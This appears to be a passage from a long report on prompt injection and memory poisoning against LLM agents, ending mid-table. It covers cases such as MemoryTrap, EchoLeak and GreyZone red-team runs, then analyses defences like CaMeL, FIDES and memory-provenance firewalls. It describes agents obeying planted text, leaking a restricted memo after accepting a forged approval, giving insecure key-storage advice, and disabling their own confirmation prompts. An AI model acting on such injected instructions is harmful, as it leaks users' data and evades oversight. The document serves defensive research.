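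The script came with one project but rewrote the agent's memory files for every project on the computer. It also changed a global setting so that text chosen by the attacker entered the model's context before every prompt. Finally, it changed the user's command-line settings so that the agent's automatic memory was switched back on whenever the user started the program. The attack therefore survived new sessions, new projects and a restart of the computer.

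Cisco first tested a harmless instruction to start every answer with a fixed phrase, and Claude followed it on every prompt. The researchers then planted bad security advice and asked Claude where to store a secret key. It recommended putting the key directly in the project's source code, where anyone with access to the code could read it. It also advised against the usual safer methods and gave no warning.

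In the version of Claude Code Cisco tested, the first 200 lines of a memory file went into the system prompt, where the model treated them as instructions written by the user. Nothing showed that a script had written them. In response, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which gives planted text less authority. Cisco does not claim that this change stops a script from rewriting the files.

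Anthropic's position is that the user of the computer is fully trusted, that scripts running as that user may change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. This fairly describes how the attack got in. A malicious script with the user's permissions could have stolen files or altered code even if there had been no agent on the machine.

But the argument is weaker on what happens afterwards. A developer who discovers the bad package and deletes it may not think to inspect the agent's memory, so the agent would go on producing insecure code. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by a Cisco researcher, calls the change the right fix for the path the team had found, but its larger concern is that other agents may also trust their saved files by default.

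MemoryTrap could have affected anyone who used Claude Code to install a malicious package, but Cisco describes only its own demonstration of the attack. It's also unclear how far the attack could spread. Help Net Security said MemoryTrap showed how one poisoned item can move between sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). Cisco demonstrated persistence across one user's sessions and projects. It listed the spread of insecure practices to teammates as a possible consequence but didn't test it.

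### The cases by cause

| Case | Cause | Evidence | Change by the vendor | Possible with no language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cache, 2023 | Plain software fault between users | Real data exposed | Patched the library and added an owner check | Yes |
| Asana MCP server, 2025 | Plain software fault between tenants | Possible exposure of real data | Fixed the server | Yes |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Injected instructions | Demonstration | Patched the service, details not public | No |
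| ChatGPT outbound channel, 2026 | Combination of injected instructions and an unguarded exit | Demonstration | Closed the exit | The exit, but not the theft by prompt |
| Coerced insider in ChatGPT, 2026 | Combination of injected instructions and excessive credentials | Demonstration | Shut down the shared service | The channel between accounts, but not the theft of email |
| MemoryTrap in Claude Code, 2026 | Combination of misused user permissions and persistent state | Demonstration | Took memory out of the system prompt | The malicious script, but not the bad advice |

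No incident in the table involves excessive credentials alone, because an overly broad credential leads to a reportable incident only when something misuses it. In the ServiceNow attack, for example, agents ran with an administrator's privileges, but the attack also depended on an injected instruction.

Only the ChatGPT cache fault and the Asana bug could have happened in full without a language model. Developers can prevent faults like these with ordinary engineering and look for them with ordinary tests. For example, they can create two test accounts, cancel requests partway through and check that neither account receives the other's records. Ordinary engineering and tests also apply to half of the coerced-insider attack. A developer could have written a note from one container and tried to read it from another, which is how Check Point confirmed the gap.

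Tests can't give the same assurance about the other half of the problem, which is that the model can be misled. OpenAI's reported fix for each of the two ChatGPT container flaws removed a way for data to leave, and Anthropic reduced the authority of a file. None of these changes requires the model to recognise every attack.

### Why these cases give no rate

Plain software faults account for both cases in the table that involved customers' data outside a laboratory, but they may not be the main danger, because users can see them more easily than injected instructions. In 2023, for example, people noticed strange titles in their chat history. An injected instruction can leave the victim with a normal-looking answer, as it did in Check Point's demonstration, so real thefts of that kind could go unreported because nobody noticed them.

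Statements that nobody exploited a flaw have similar limits. The GCVE entry for EchoLeak includes a finding by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, of no exploitation, but CISA recorded it three days after the flaw became public. Microsoft is better placed to know because it runs the service, but its statement is reliable only if its logs would show an attack designed to look like normal use, and outsiders can't check those logs.

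Publication is also selective. OpenAI had found the outbound channel before Check Point reported it, so the public might never have heard of the flaw if Check Point hadn't found it too. Outside researchers tend to study famous products and publish the attacks that work. Researchers at Aim Labs, Cisco and Check Point also work for companies that sell security products, which gives them a reason to publicise dramatic findings. This doesn't make the technical findings wrong, and the vendors fixed all the flaws. But a product with no published incidents may simply have been studied less, or its vendor may disclose less.

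The 1.2% in OpenAI's account is the only figure here with a known denominator. It means that 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during nine hours of one incident may have had data exposed. It can't be used to estimate how often multi-tenant services leak data or how often attackers succeed.

### GreyZone's tests of working applications

Controlled tests could fill part of this gap, because the researchers know how many attacks they tried. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 46 attack scenarios, built from 10 open-source agent applications made by other developers. The applications handle work such as coding, email, banking, trading and office collaboration. Most earlier benchmarks put agents in environments built for the test, which may leave out the permission checks and workflow of a real product.

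GreyZone, published in November 2026, mainly evaluates automated red-teaming services, which generate attacks and send them to an application to look for weaknesses. Companies increasingly use these services, but when one finds nothing, the agent may have resisted the attacks or the attacks may have been poor. GreyZone gives different services the same targets and access so that researchers can compare them.

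Each scenario specifies the application's starting state, a security rule, the violation the attacker aims for and the actions the attacker can take. In one scenario, an online shopper asks an agent to read product reviews and summarise recent orders. The attacker is a seller who can post a review but can't see the shopper's orders, and who tries to make the agent email them to the seller. A separate program checks the outgoing email for real customer data, rather than relying on the agent's claim to have sent it or on the red-teaming service's verdict.

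Some of GreyZone's security rules are restrictions already in the application, some follow from the user's task, and the researchers added others for the experiment. A violation therefore doesn't always mean that the product failed to do what its developers promised. The researchers also replaced some outside services, including Gmail and a trading platform, with simulations so that they could reset everything between runs.

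Zhou and colleagues connected four red-teaming services to the benchmark but have reported only two runs so far, both with one of them, Promptfoo. The model GLM-4.7 wrote the attack messages, and Promptfoo used the agent's replies to plan the next attempt.

**Letta Code.** This coding agent, running on GLM-5.3-Flash, answered requests from members of a shared software project. Promptfoo posed as a member and had ten messages to obtain a secret key from the agent's environment, but failed. The agent agreed to try the key in a login test and reported that it produced an error. Promptfoo then cited the error to ask for the full login request, which contained the key, and the agent refused again. In its first reply, the agent had also disclosed the key's length and part of a fingerprint computed from it. The checking program looked only for the key itself, so it didn't count these smaller disclosures.

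**Clawith** is an office platform that gives each agent its own workspace and lets agents message each other. One agent, Morty, served an ordinary group of staff, while a private agent, Meeseeks, held a memo about a company takeover, marked for management only. Both ran on GLM-4.7. Promptfoo posed as a member of the group who could not contact Meeseeks and had five messages to get the memo's bid limit, contact name or deadline.

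Morty refused the opening request and the next two, narrower ones. In the fourth message, Promptfoo claimed that the project lead had given approval on Slack and supplied a supposed quotation. Morty accepted the claim without checking with the project lead. In the fifth, Promptfoo told Morty to message Meeseeks directly. The platform allowed this because the two agents already had permission to communicate. Morty's message did not mention who was asking or the earlier dispute over access. Meeseeks read the memo, including the warning that it was for management only, and sent back all three details. Morty then posted them to the group.

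The platform correctly identified Morty as the sender, but Meeseeks could not determine that an ordinary member of staff had initiated the request. If Morty's message had carried that person's verified identity, software outside the two models could have checked that identity against the list of people allowed to read the memo. The false approval would then have made no difference, even if Morty accepted it.

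One successful run proves that the attack was possible with these models and settings, but doesn't establish a success rate. Repeated runs from the same starting state would show how often each attack succeeds on the tested setup, though not how often anyone attempts it against a real company. Promptfoo's failure against Letta Code is even weaker evidence of safety, since another service or more messages might have succeeded. Zhou and colleagues plan to compare more services across the benchmark. They received no commercial funding for the work, unlike the security companies that reported most of the published incidents.

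## Can the agent be kept from acting on what untrusted text says?

Recent models still follow planted instructions some of the time. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a red-teaming exercise with 272,000 attacks, in which attacks succeeded against all 13 frontier models, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Designers can instead assume that the model may obey Oscar's ticket, and build the surrounding software so that obeying it achieves little. The main technique is information-flow control, which labels data by trust or secrecy and enforces rules on where labelled data may go and what it may influence.

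### How labels combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each value an integrity label that marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label that can list the people allowed to read it. Ordinary code sets the initial labels based on where the data came from. Clara's request is trusted, while the body of a ticket is untrusted because anyone can write a ticket.

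When a program or a model combines several values, the result gets the trust level of its least trusted input. Only people allowed to read every input can read the result.

Suppose Clara asks the assistant to summarise ticket 5012, which Oscar wrote, together with Alder's internal notes on the order, and to email the summary to Alder's refunds manager. Ana, Clara and the manager may read the ticket, but only Clara and the manager may read the notes. Writing ⊔ for the combination of two labels,

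trust(summary) = untrusted ⊔ trusted = untrusted,

readers(summary) = {Ana, Clara, manager} ∩ {Clara, manager} = {Clara, manager}.

Since nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt shaped a model's answer, the answer inherits the combined label of the whole prompt. This rule is very restrictive for an ordinary agent. Once the agent has read Oscar's ticket, its context and every tool call it then proposes are untrusted. A policy that allows consequential actions only on trusted calls would therefore block the email Clara asked for.

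### A planner that never reads the ticket

Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, proposed in 2023, avoids this by splitting the work between two models. A planner receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and chooses the actions. A reader processes untrusted text but has no tools and can only return a value. Oscar's ticket therefore can't make the reader send an email, though it can still distort the value the reader returns.

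Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built CaMeL on this pattern in 2025. Its planner writes a complete Python program before any tool runs. For Clara's request, the program might be:

```
ticket  = read_ticket(5012)
notes   = read_order_notes(5012)
summary = reader("Summarise the complaint and the notes", ticket, notes)
send_email(to=refunds_manager, body=summary)
```

Oscar's text can't add a fifth line, because the planner finished the program without receiving that text. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program and tracks a label for each value.

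| Value | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's address, from Alder's staff directory | Trusted | Ana, Clara, manager |
| Ticket body | Untrusted | Ana, Clara, manager |
| Order notes | Trusted | Clara, manager |
| Summary | Untrusted | Clara, manager |

Before the email goes out, the interpreter passes the call and its labels to a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's policies as Python functions that allow or deny a call and give a reason. A sensible policy here would require a trusted address and a recipient who is allowed to read the body. The email to the manager meets both conditions, so it goes out. If Clara had asked the assistant to send the summary to Oscar, the policy would have denied the call, because Oscar isn't allowed to read the notes.

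FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the planner chooses one call at a time:

1. The planner requests the ticket. The software sees that the body is less trusted than the planner's context, so it stores the body in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner requests the order notes. In the version that Costa and colleagues tested, only low trust causes the software to hide a value, so the planner can read the notes directly.
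3. The planner asks the reader for a summary of the ticket and the notes. The software stores the answer in another variable, labelled untrusted and readable only by Clara and the manager.
4. The planner proposes an email to the manager with that variable as its body. The call itself is trusted, because the planner has never seen Oscar's words. The software inserts the summary, checks the policy and sends the email.

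A FIDES planner can adapt its next step to any trusted result it sees, whereas CaMeL's planner has to prepare for each possibility in advance. The FIDES planner can also read a variable's contents, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks later consequential actions.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with injections planted in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues published their results, mostly obtained with GPT-4o, in May 2025. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

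| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, policy checks | FIDES, policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, after the researchers removed cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged. Hiding text from the planner therefore wasn't enough alone, because the planner could still open a variable. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks for two reasons. The policies let many travel tools run on untrusted input, so the checks didn't reduce the ordinary agent's performance, and GPT-4o struggled with the variables FIDES uses. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

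The test also made labelling easier than it would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. The support firm would have to label its fields without knowing which ones Oscar will use.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's own evaluation recorded two successful injections. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark's text matching counted as a success for the attacker. In the other, a document told the agent whom to pay.

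Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. It completed 67% and 71% of the runs with its policies off, but only 37.5% with them on. No attack succeeded with the policies on, though some attacked runs never finished. The researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own agent, Randori, but they also cite another group's test, in which CaMeL with its policies on completed only 7 of 21 Slack tasks.

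They also found that 97 of 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack required an action that a plan for the user's task would never include. An agent that plans before reading untrusted text generally defeats these attacks without any labels. Only the other 47 combinations test the labels and policies, so a high overall security score is weak evidence that they work well.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) tested CaMeL with five models and no security policies, which isolates the effect of separating the planner from the reader. On 112 professional tasks, the separation lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Stronger models appear to lose less when they have to plan without seeing untrusted text.

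Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested security on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL separately. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence, although they warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

Every attack that got past CaMeL used laundering. One agent placed text from its reader in a message to another agent, whose planner treated the message as an instruction from its user. The fix gives each message a separate slot for data, which the receiving planner can't read, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attacks succeeded, but performance on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points.

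### Leaks that the labels miss

A label protects data only if the software updates it correctly at every step. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL doesn't always do so. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays "yes" and CaMeL still labels it public. The program can then send an email whenever the variable is "yes", and the email reveals that the balance is high.

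CaMeL also retries failed programs in an ordinary loop that its labels don't cover. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Garby and colleagues address this with a small programming language that tracks labels throughout, including in the retry loop, and a machine-checked proof that its labels hold. FIDES also has a proof, but of a weaker property, so an attacker who can see the order of its tool calls may still infer something about secret data.

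Even with correct labels, the system needs suitable policies. *CaMeLoT* criticises CaMeL's policies for being "temporally local", meaning that they check only the current call. They can't enforce a rule such as one refund per ticket, which depends on earlier calls. Costa and colleagues say that developers could extend their system to check the history of actions as well.

### Whose instruction led to this action?

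Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that developers need a definition of a secure agent before they can judge a defence. Theirs has four parts:

- **Instruction integrity** requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. If the user tells the agent to follow a recipe, the recipe's steps count, but only within that task.
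- **Data-flow integrity** keeps data from reaching destinations that its source doesn't permit.
- **Judgment integrity** requires irrelevant persuasion to leave a decision unchanged. If *J*(*q*, *d*) is the decision on request *q* given data *d*, and δ is added text that shouldn't affect the correct answer, then *J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*).
- **Tool integrity** requires each tool to do only what its documentation describes.

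They find no existing defence that achieves all four. They credit CaMeL with fully enforcing instruction and data-flow integrity, but the leaks that Garby and colleagues found show that it doesn't fully enforce data-flow integrity. CaMeL provides neither of the other two, because it assumes honest tools and can't stop Oscar's emotional account of a broken chair from swaying the reader's view of his claim.

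The definition of instruction integrity also needs to be stricter for a shared service. Ben is an authenticated user, so an action in Ana's session that traces back to Ben's instruction would satisfy the current definition. At the support desk, the instruction should come from the principal of the current session and fall within that principal's task scope.

### What the enclave paper proves

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) avoids the need for a separate policy for each task by comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. The agent has relative integrity if an attacker can only make it do things that the reference agent would also do for some text the attacker could write.

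For example, suppose a user tells an agent to pay the invoice in an email. If text in the invoice causes the agent to make a second payment, relative integrity fails, because the reference makes only one payment. If the text causes the agent to change the payee, relative integrity still holds, because the attacker could have put that name in the payee field from the start.

A stronger property, relative robustness, also covers leaks. It requires the same runs of the reference to reproduce both the leak and the accompanying actions. Dongol illustrates the difference with a support desk where a model compares a customer's email with the correct credential. An attacker could use one persuasive email to get any customer's order details, but would need each customer's credential to get them from the reference. The desk becomes safe if the model only extracts the credential from the email and ordinary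 code does the comparison.

The main result for agents concerns a fence, a monitor that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. If the fence withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and returns them only in a fresh session, the agent has both properties. This holds for any plan and however easily the model obeys injected text, but it rests on several assumptions:

- The agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text.
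- The plan, the monitor and the user's own input are trustworthy.
- Each injection that the model obeys leads to a single tool call, and the agent doesn't store the result.

Dongol's earlier *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proved the result only for leaks. It adds that when an injection runs whole programs, a fence is enough only if those programs run in a sandbox.

The theorem rules out extra actions and the leaks they would cause. It doesn't rule out errors in the plan or wrong values in planned actions, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish its work. It also doesn't cover designs that split the planner from the reader, where an attacker can influence an answer that the plan then uses, so Dongol examines those designs individually. A fence would block the legitimate invoice payment along with the injected one. A list of approved payees blocks less, but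 it allows a second payment to anyone on the list.

The enclaves in the paper's subtitle are protected areas of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read or change. Dongol applies the same definitions to programs that keep some functions inside an enclave and move others outside, comparing them with a reference program that keeps everything inside. Dongol proves integrity by showing that the divided program either gives the same answers as the reference or stops early. In each proven case, if an outside value replaces the enclave's own calculation, the enclave either checks that value against data that outsiders can't alter or doesn't use it. The proofs assume that the enclave's trusted channels work, and they leave out the hardware, the compiler and side channels such as timing. They don't show that running an agent in an enclave makes it safe, and Oscar's ticket would still arrive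 there as ordinary input.

### What these defences cost in use

**Plans that depend on the text.** If Clara asks the assistant to deal with Alder's new tickets, the planner can't choose the steps until something reads them. Costa and colleagues count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks as tasks of this kind.

FIDES's design lets the reader answer yes or no, or choose from a fixed list, and the planner may see that answer. Oscar can then influence the choice but can't add an option, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. Limiting the answers helps only if every option is safe. If the list includes "issue a refund", Oscar can get what he wants without adding an option. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs, where the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions, CaMeL's planner wrote a program with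 a branch for every tool. With the policies off, whoever controlled the file could choose the agent's actions.

When an agent combines data, the result carries the restrictions of every source. Suppose Clara wants one summary of the complaints at both companies. Ana, Clara and the manager may read Alder's tickets, and Ben and Clara may read Birch's, so only Clara may read the summary. This label correctly keeps the tenants apart, but it also means she can't send the summary to anyone. Similarly, a result that draws on any untrusted text is labelled untrusted, so after a few steps most of what a support assistant handles may be untrusted.

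Developers can add endorsement, an explicit step that treats a value as trusted for a specific purpose. Randori's planner can add such steps before any outside text arrives. When Garby and colleagues removed this ability, completed banking runs fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. With endorsement available, the attack succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

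The software could ask Clara whenever a policy would block a call, but she would then have to approve every refund. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent prompts cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. They don't measure how often this happens.

In Dongol's analysis, if a user approves the next use of a tool, an injection can make the agent use that approval for a call the user didn't intend. Approving an exact call, such as a transfer of a specific amount to a specific account, prevents this.

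The agent also mustn't be able to turn off confirmation prompts. In 2025, GitHub Copilot's agent mode required confirmation before running commands but not before editing a project's settings file, where one setting disabled all confirmations. An instruction hidden in a source file could make the agent change that setting and then run a command without confirmation. Later versions of the editor require confirmation before the agent edits such files.

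### A safe plan with the wrong account number

Clara now asks the assistant to refund the order in ticket 5012 to the account the customer gives. The planner writes a reasonable program that reads the ticket, has the reader extract the order number and account, looks up the price and pays. In the ticket, Oscar has entered the number of another customer's expensive order and his own account. The ticket contains no instruction to the model, and the program runs as written, within Alder's data and with Clara's authority.

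A strict policy would refuse the payment because the account number came from an untrusted ticket, but it would also refuse refunds to honest customers. If the firm endorses account numbers from tickets to let refunds through, Oscar gets the money. Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The user had asked the agent to make a payment using the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Debenedetti and colleagues had excluded this case from the threats that CaMeL was designed to stop.

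The payment service can do better by checking the values against records that Oscar can't edit. It could confirm that the ticket's sender placed the order, and refund only the card used to pay for it. Oscar then couldn't redirect the money by writing a different account number.

### When the next session trusts the summary

Suppose the assistant saves its summary of Oscar's ticket as a note, including his false claim about managers' approval for late refunds. During Clara's session, the interpreter labels the summary as untrusted. If the memory store keeps only the text, that label is lost when the session ends.

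If the application loads the note as trusted guidance when Ana logs in, the planner may write a plan that skips the approval, even if CaMeL or FIDES enforces its rules perfectly in both sessions. Dongol's fence can safely return the tools in a new session only because that session starts with no untrusted text in its context. Loading the saved note breaks that condition. Qu and colleagues require the marks on sensitive data to persist across sessions. The memory store must likewise save the mark on Oscar's claim with the note.

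## Can a memory's authority be tied to where it really came from?

Suppose the assistant is researching backup services for Alder and reads a web page that an attacker controls. The page contains a planted instruction for agents to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The assistant saves a note about the page in its own words. Weeks later, Clara asks about backups, and the assistant retrieves the note and sends the customer list to the attacker.

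In an example based on *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026), an assistant summarises a page written by a stranger and saves the summary as a note. Nothing in the note shows that a stranger wrote the original. A defence has to limit the note's authority, meaning what the agent may do based on it, and tie that limit to something that rewriting can't change.

Summarising can routinely hide where a memory came from. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had several language models condense what an agent had read into memories, using a prompt that didn't mention sources. In attack cases based on AgentDojo, 95.8 to 100% of the memories presented outside text as the user's own history, an established procedure or something the user had confirmed. With one model, 99% of memories had lost their source this way, but only 8.3%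 of the attacks succeeded, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that the stored memories are safe.

In a set of invented tasks, a filter that searched finished memories for signs of their origin made no difference to attacks, which succeeded 86.7% of the time with or without it. The software has to record the source when the agent writes the memory, because the finished text may no longer contain it.

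### Three laundering channels

Louck describes three ways to make an untrusted item look trustworthy without any trusted party vouching for it:

- **Self-summarisation.** The agent rewrites the attacker's text as its own note.
- **Trusted-tool echo.** A tool that the operator trusts returns text the attacker wrote. Alder's ticket search does this whenever it returns Oscar's ticket.
- **Manufactured corroboration.** The attacker plants several items that agree. Oscar could send three tickets from three addresses, all giving the same new bank account for a supplier.

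A defence that checks only a memory's text can fail against all three attacks. Recording who wrote each memory doesn't stop the first, because the assistant did write that memory. Counting how many memories agree makes the third attack easier.

### Signed notes with a record of their parents

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) stores a signed record with every memory. The record contains the text, the writer, a trust level and a list of parents, which are the earlier entries in the model's context when it wrote this one. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new entry. The writer's digital signature covers the whole record, so nobody can change the trust level without invalidating the signature. A separate log keeps a fingerprint of every entry, and deleting an entry adds a marker to the log instead of erasing the history.

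The trust levels run from 0 for trusted content to 3 for external content. A new entry *c* takes the least trusted level among its influential parents:

trust(*c*) = max {trust(*p*) : *p* is a parent of *c* and *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ}.

Here *w*(*p*, *c*) is the weight of parent *p*, and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. Suppose τ = 0.3 and Oscar's ticket, which has level 3, influenced a note. If the ticket's weight is 0.9, the note also gets level 3.

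Before a sensitive tool call, the software checks the memories used to produce the call's arguments. If one derives from external content, the software can refuse the call, ask the user or replace the suspect value with one from a trusted source, such as a payee from a verified bill instead of one from a planted note. In scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, this approach blocked all 13 values supplied by the attacker and completed 9 of the 13 intended actions. A rule that refused every sensitive action once untrusted text was present completed none.

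Ouyang and Hou first tested three kinds of memory attack with a script in place of a language model. Signatures alone stopped one kind, and the full MemLineage design stopped all three. These results confirm that the rules work as intended in those cases, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed against real agents. In a small test with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage.

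The weights are the weak point. The simplest method gives weight 1 to everything in the context, which keeps the untrusted label but also marks notes that the untrusted text barely affected. A second language model can estimate the influence more selectively, but its estimates may fall as the agent keeps rewriting a note. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose weight at the *k*th rewriting is 0.9 × 0.7^(*k* − 1). The first five weights are

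0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22.

With τ = 0.3, the fifth weight is too low to count, so the entry has no influential parent. MemLineage treats such entries as trusted by default. Oscar's claim would therefore become fully trusted after five rewritings.

Ouyang and Hou report this failure themselves, along with two others. An attack also gets through if the agent omits the untrusted parent from the record, or if trusted material pushes that parent's weight below the threshold. Operators can refuse sensitive actions that rely on entries with no recorded parent, but this also blocks a reminder that the user typed directly. They can also lower the threshold, which keeps more labels but also marks more notes as untrusted.

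### Matching an action's risk to its source

Xu and colleagues' Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall stores each memory's text with its source, trust level, history of changes, risk labels and a flag showing whether it derives from outside content. The model writes the text, but only the surrounding platform can set the fields that determine authority. If Oscar writes "confirmed by the user" in a ticket, those words don't affect the memory's trust level.

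Sources have a fixed order of authority, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The firewall requires more authority for riskier actions.

| Action | Minimum authority |
|---|---|
| Searching or reading | External |
| Opening a saved workflow or navigating to an account | User history |
| Sending, posting or deleting | User-confirmed |
| Buying or paying | User-confirmed |
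| Changing a password or other secret | User-confirmed |

A memory may combine several sources, so the firewall works at the level of single claims. A claim *q* in memory *m* can have no more authority than its least trusted supporting source:

auth(*q*, *m*) ≤ min {auth(*o*) : *o* supports *q*}.

The platform can raise a memory's authority only by recording a confirmation for the same user, target, type of risk and scope. Ordinary code finds the memories that support a call by using their identifiers or matching values such as account numbers and file names. If several memories match, it uses the lowest authority among them. A confirmed note about Alder's courier therefore can't raise the authority of a bank account from Oscar's ticket.

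In tests on a local website, where an attack counted as successful only if it changed something on the server, all 20 attacks succeeded without a defence. The firewall stopped all 20 and allowed all five legitimate actions. Xu and colleagues also turned 3,680 web pages into stored memories. The firewall let none of the attacks through, compared with 60.9% for a prompt filter.

These zeros follow almost directly from the set-up, in which the platform had correctly labelled the attacker's memories as external and the legitimate high-risk actions came with recorded confirmations. The tests show that the gate applies its policy, but they don't measure how reliably a real platform would produce those labels.

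The more informative experiments, which remove part of the system, show that the firewall needs both the gate and reliable source records. When the memory text mentioned its source but no gate checked the recorded fields, attacks on one set of invented tasks succeeded 96.7% of the time. When the gate ran without reliable source records, it stopped every attack on those tasks but also every legitimate action.

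It also needs the search to return the right confirmation. With 20 distracting memories in the store, only 79.4% of legitimate actions succeeded when the search returned 10 results, compared with 99.0% when it returned 20. No unauthorised action got through in either case.

### Authority fixed when the note is written

Louck's design, TMA-NM, starts from a definition of what laundering exploits. A defence *D* assigns each memory *x* a level of authority, with untrusted below agent and agent below trusted. The defence is malleable if, for some memory *x* and some sequence of laundering steps *t*,

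*D*(*t*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*).

The attacker can raise the memory's authority without real consent from a trusted party. The defence is non-malleable if *D*(*t*(*x*)) ≤ *D*(*x*) for every memory *x* and every such sequence *t*.

TMA-NM records each item's content, origin, scope, time of writing and permitted use. A monitor outside the model sets the origin based on the channel the content arrived through. Untrusted items can't justify any consequential action, such as making a payment or changing a setting. The agent's own notes can inform answers, while content from users and trusted tools can justify actions. Anything derived from untrusted content is also untrusted, including a trusted tool's output if its input was untrusted.

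There are two ways to raise a memory's authority. At least two independent trusted sources can confirm the value, or the user can give a fresh approval for the exact action. Sources count as independent only if they have separate identities, different operators and no common data source. An approval covers one tool, one value and one amount, and the system accepts it only once.

Suppose Oscar's ticket claims that Alder's supplier, Larch, has a new bank account. The assistant saves a note, and Clara later asks it to pay Larch's invoice for £2,400. The monitor runs these steps before the payment:

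1. Take the security-relevant value *v* from the call, here the payee's account number.
2. Find *U*, the retrieved untrusted items that push the agent towards *v*.
3. If *U* is empty, allow the payment.
4. Otherwise find *C*, the independent trusted sources that confirm *v*.
5. If *C* contains at least two sources, allow the payment.
6. If the user has given a fresh approval for this exact payment, use it up and allow the payment.
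7. Otherwise refuse.

| Case | *U* | Sources in *C* | Matching approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account comes from Alder's supplier register | Empty | Not checked | Not needed | Allow |
| The account comes only from Oscar's ticket | One note | 0 | No | Refuse |
| Three of Oscar's tickets give the same account | Three notes | 0 | No | Refuse |
| Larch has really moved, and the register and the bank confirm it | One note | 2 | Not needed | Allow |
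| Only the register confirms it, and Clara approves the payment | One note | 1 | Yes | Allow once |
| The model changes the account after Clara's approval | One note | 0 | No | Refuse |

The monitor could ask Clara for approval instead of refusing and ending the task. The last case assumes the changed account also comes from an untrusted note.

In the first case, if an attacker changes the supplier register itself, the payment goes through because the wrong account comes from a trusted tool and *U* is empty. The rule of two sources applies only when an untrusted item influences the value. Louck accepts that a fully compromised trusted tool is the main remaining risk.

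A false reason for a refund is harder to catch than a false account number. Oscar's other claim, that late refunds no longer need a manager's approval, doesn't supply a payee. If the assistant refunds the card on the original order, the account number comes from the order service. *U* is then empty and step 3 allows the refund, unless the monitor also counts the false rule as an influence on the account number.

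### What the three theorems establish

Louck wrote a formal model of storing, retrieving and acting on memories, and used a program called a model checker to explore every state that the model can reach. Three results follow:

- **T1, malleable checks aren't enough.** If the gate decides from the text, or from a derivation link worked out from the text, the attacker can cause an unauthorised action. The checker found a sequence of three steps in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.
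- **T2, the system must record the origin at write time.** When Louck removed this record from the model, the checker found a sequence that broke the security rule.
- **T3, the full design is enough.** With the origin fixed at write time, and authority raised only by enough independent sources or a fresh approval, none of the model's 3,270 reachable states broke the rule.

The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two sources. Louck also used the checker to show that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one, then argued by hand that this doesn't depend on the number of slots or sessions. A full machine-checked proof for systems of any size remains future work.

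The theorems also depend on the assumption in Louck's model that a paraphrase can change the text and the derivation link, but never the recorded origin. Given that assumption, it is unsurprising that a gate based on origin withstands paraphrasing and the others fail. In a real agent, much of the engineering problem is keeping the correct origin attached through every rewrite.

### How far the 68% and 0% can be trusted

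Louck compared TMA-NM with three other kinds of defence on eight models from six vendors, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1. The table gives percentages pooled over the models. The laundering figure is an average over the three channels, and the last column covers legitimate actions whose only source was untrusted.

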